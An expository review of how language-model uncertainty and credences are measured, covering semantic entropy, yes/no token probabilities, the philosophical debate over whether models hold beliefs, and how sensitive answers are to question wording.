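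The theorem is convincing, but the experiment's benchmark can penalise a preference among right answers more than actual errors. For example, Wikipedia mentions Elsa more often than Anna, but both are right answers. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9 nats. A model that says "Elsa" 60% of the time, "Anna" 30% and a wrong name 10% has an epistemic uncertainty of only about 0.1 nats.

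Tomov and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that models do better on facts that occur often in text, and that an ideal model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in that data. That may be true, but it makes p* a standard for how often a model should say something. The near-random results show that entropy is a poor guide to whether a model's answers match the frequencies in Wikipedia. They are weaker evidence that entropy can't predict wrong answers to such questions. The experiments of Ilia and Aziz are more relevant to that claim.

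### The same mistake every time

Models often repeat the same mistake on questions that people often get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that used the model's internal states reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92. The model might have information about the truth that its answers don't reveal, but the classifiers may also have learned to recognise popular misconceptions.

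Consistent behaviour can be misleading in longer tasks too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) had AI agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly and recorded the steps they took. Consistent agents were generally right more often. But on hard tasks, agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of task and model, and the automatic marking counted 52 of these as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in an unexpected wording, so roughly 36 of the 61 were actually wrong.

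*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposes also checking whether different models disagree. This can expose a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that all the models learned from the same websites.

Whether semantic entropy fails in these cases depends on what we want it to measure. If a model really believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an entropy of zero correctly reflects its lack of doubt but doesn't warn the user that the answer is wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* cites a related analysis for the point that disagreement among answers should not be confused with unreliability. A user deciding whether to trust an answer mostly cares about reliability, but one who asks how sure the model is wants to know its credence, if it has one.

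### Whether models have credences

Researchers often write that a model is "75% confident" in something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean this literally. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and point out that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. This would be a problem only if the model had a confidence of its own that the numbers might not match.

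Keeling and Street think models plausibly have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. The best evidence they find is that simple classifiers can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief. It could be something like a desire, if the model tended to "want" true things. Even if it is a belief, it might not come in degrees.

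Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether an internal state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false belief is a mistake in a way that imagining something false is not. If a model has been trained only to predict text, its internal states are supposed to predict the text well, even where the text is false. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change what its internal states are supposed to do, and they may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they think is true. That seems a tolerable weakness, because people also learn much of what they believe from teachers who are sometimes wrong.

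Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and classifiers predicted from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But most theories of belief also require stable dispositions to act. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests such dispositions, but not decisively.

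A more practical test is whether treating a model as if it had credences helps predict its behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions are good for highly capable models and generally improve with capability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence is high when it receives evidence that fits the question and low when the evidence is irrelevant, as one would expect of a credence.

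Smolin and Wilder's result seems the most important of these, because a number that described the response to only one prompt would not help predict responses to others. The result may not satisfy Keeling and Street, who think researchers are claiming that a credence is a real internal state that causes the model's behaviour, rather than a useful summary of that behaviour. The summary may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model will say when asked in a different way.

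### From the probability of "yes" to a credence

If models do have credences, someone still has to measure them. Keeling and Street examine three methods and find problems with each.

One way to measure how strongly a model believes something is to ask how confident it is. Because the software picks tokens at random, a reply such as "75%" is only one of several it could have given.

The second method is to ask the same question many times and look at the spread of answers, as semantic entropy does. The spread depends on two settings the user chooses, the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and excluding no tokens. This removes the distortion those settings cause, but Keeling and Street see no positive reason to think the resulting spread reflects the model's credences.

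The third is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and read the credence from the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| First token of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.45 |
| "yes" or "sure" | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The simplest rule gives a credence of 0.45, the probability of "Yes", but this ignores other ways of agreeing. Adding these gives 0.65. The probabilities for agreement and disagreement then add up to only 0.80, so a third rule divides by this total:

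credence = P(agree) / ( P(agree) + P(disagree) ) = 0.65 / 0.80 = 0.81

Keeling and Street reject this rule too, because it leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Including the word would mean combining its token probability of 0.12 with the credence its meaning suggests, perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. These are on different scales, and there is no obvious way to turn them into one number.

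Hofweber and colleagues defend essentially the same ratio. They leave out answers that express how sure the model is, because those answers should match the credence. If "I'm certain" counted towards the credence, we could not properly check whether a model says it only when its credence is high. They treat "I'm quite sure that Fincher directed it" as an ordinary "yes" plus a comment.

This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the measurement, but the ratio gives strange results when a model mostly hedges. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.08 and "no" with 0.02. The ratio gives a credence of 0.8, although the model answers yes or no only 10% of the time. Reporting the discarded probability alongside the ratio would at least show the user how often the model hedges.

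The ratio also allows incoherent credences, such as 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, since people can be incoherent too, but they argue that a model trained to be truthful ought to avoid it. Their argument uses the Brier score, with the squared gaps added up instead of averaged. For credences of 0.7 and 0.6, the error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it is false. For credences of 0.55 and 0.45, the error is 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.61 if it is false, so they are closer to the truth either way.

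A deeper difficulty is that the probability of "yes" is still the frequency of an assertion. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and has to answer yes or no will normally say "yes" every time. Training that rewards right answers pushes a model in the same direction. If the claim has a 70% chance of being true and the model says "yes" with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

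This is highest when q is 1. So the kind of training that Hofweber and colleagues think could give a model beliefs may also stop the probability of "yes" from matching the strength of those beliefs. Training that penalises confident mistakes more heavily can avoid this. For example, a logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when q is 0.7.

### Asking about one claim at a time

Despite these problems, asking yes-or-no questions solves the difficulty with primes. If we ask a model separately whether 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime, it can answer "yes" with a probability near 1 each time. These probabilities add up to about 4 without contradiction, because all four claims can be true. The model's tendency to name one prime over another no longer affects the result. A model that mistakenly believes Sydney is Australia's capital would still answer "yes" when asked whether it is, which correctly reports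 the model's credence.

Asking a model whether its own answer is true has been a poor way to detect mistakes, at least with older models. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy did far better on TriviaQA, and their 2024 experiments gave a similar result. This does not settle which method is closer to the model's credence, because even a perfect measure of credence would miss mistakes that the model believes.

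*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) attaches confidence to a single claim without asking the model about it. The software samples k more answers to the original question and calculates

confidence = 1 − (number of answers that contradict the claim) / k

When someone asks for any prime, "3" and "7" don't contradict each other, so both get a confidence of 1. "March 1879" and "1879" also count as supporting each other. But an answer that doesn't contradict a claim may not support it either. If a model names a birthplace once and says "I don't know" in all the other samples, the formula, applied literally, gives that birthplace a confidence of 1.

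The paper also examines whether models' wording, such as "I think" or "definitely", matches this measure. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which the paper calls weak alignment. A user who judges the consistency of a model's answers by its tone will therefore often be wrong.

### When the wording changes and the claim doesn't

Asking about one claim removes the variety in the answers, but the question itself can still be worded in different ways. Keeling and Street point out that a model can give different probabilities when asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?". Any rule that infers the model's credence from only one of these questions makes an arbitrary choice between them.

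The largest shift in Dixon's experiment, 0.134, is enough to move a claim from 0.85 to just under 0.72, which would take it across many thresholds an application might use.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, study the stability of answers on a larger scale. They put a neutral sentence in front of a question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compare 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to the altered versions. Their score is higher when the distribution of answers changes less. The table compares the score's AUROC, averaged over 16 models, with that of three other methods.

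| Test | Add a neutral sentence | Repeat the question | Reword the question | Ask for a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Long factual texts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Programming | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Short factual answers | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| School statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

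The new score has an advantage that Wu and colleagues don't discuss. If a model chooses evenly among four primes with or without the extra sentence, its distribution doesn't change, so the score is high, as it should be. But the score is also high for a model that always answers "Sydney", so it doesn't help detect repeated mistakes.

Surprisingly, rewording the question predicted mistakes slightly less well than repeating it on all six tests. This may be because a paraphrase can change what the question means, which makes the answers vary too. Wu and colleagues mention such changes in meaning as a general weakness of the method.

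These results concern which answer a model gives, not how much its confidence in a fixed statement changes. We can split the uncertainty about a fixed statement much as the chain rule split an answer's entropy into wording and meaning. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording and 0.5 to another, and we weight the two wordings equally. The average probability is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.61 nats. The entropies for the separate wordings are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, with an average of 0.51. The remaining 0.10 nats, about a sixth of the apparent doubt, come from the questioner's choice of wording.

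If both sentences express one proposition and the model has one credence in it, two different probabilities can't both be that credence. The measurement may be wrong, perhaps because one phrasing makes "yes" a more natural reply. Or the model may not treat the two sentences as equivalent, like the philosopher who doubts that every lawyer is an attorney. It may also have no settled credence and produce one only when asked a particular question. Asking the model whether the two sentences mean the same thing would help show whether it treats them as equivalent. Asking about the negation as well would reveal a general tendency to say "yes".

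Some of the variation in a model's answers may come from the claim itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models classify texts using 64 different prompts. For most models, the labels varied substantially more between prompts when people also disagreed about the text. Small differences between prompts are more likely to change the answer when a text is borderline.

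Arithmetic also makes extreme confidence look stable. If a change of wording triples the odds of "yes", a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.75, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.997. A model that has learned to answer "yes" with near certainty can therefore seem to hold very firm beliefs, even when wording affects its odds just as strongly. Comparing odds instead of probabilities would avoid this.

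Researchers who measure how a model's confidence changes when a claim is reworded have to decide which rewordings leave the claim unchanged. "Is Tek tall?" and "Is Tek tall for a man?" are the same question if the first assumes a comparison with other men. Otherwise, a model that gives them different probabilities may be answering both correctly.
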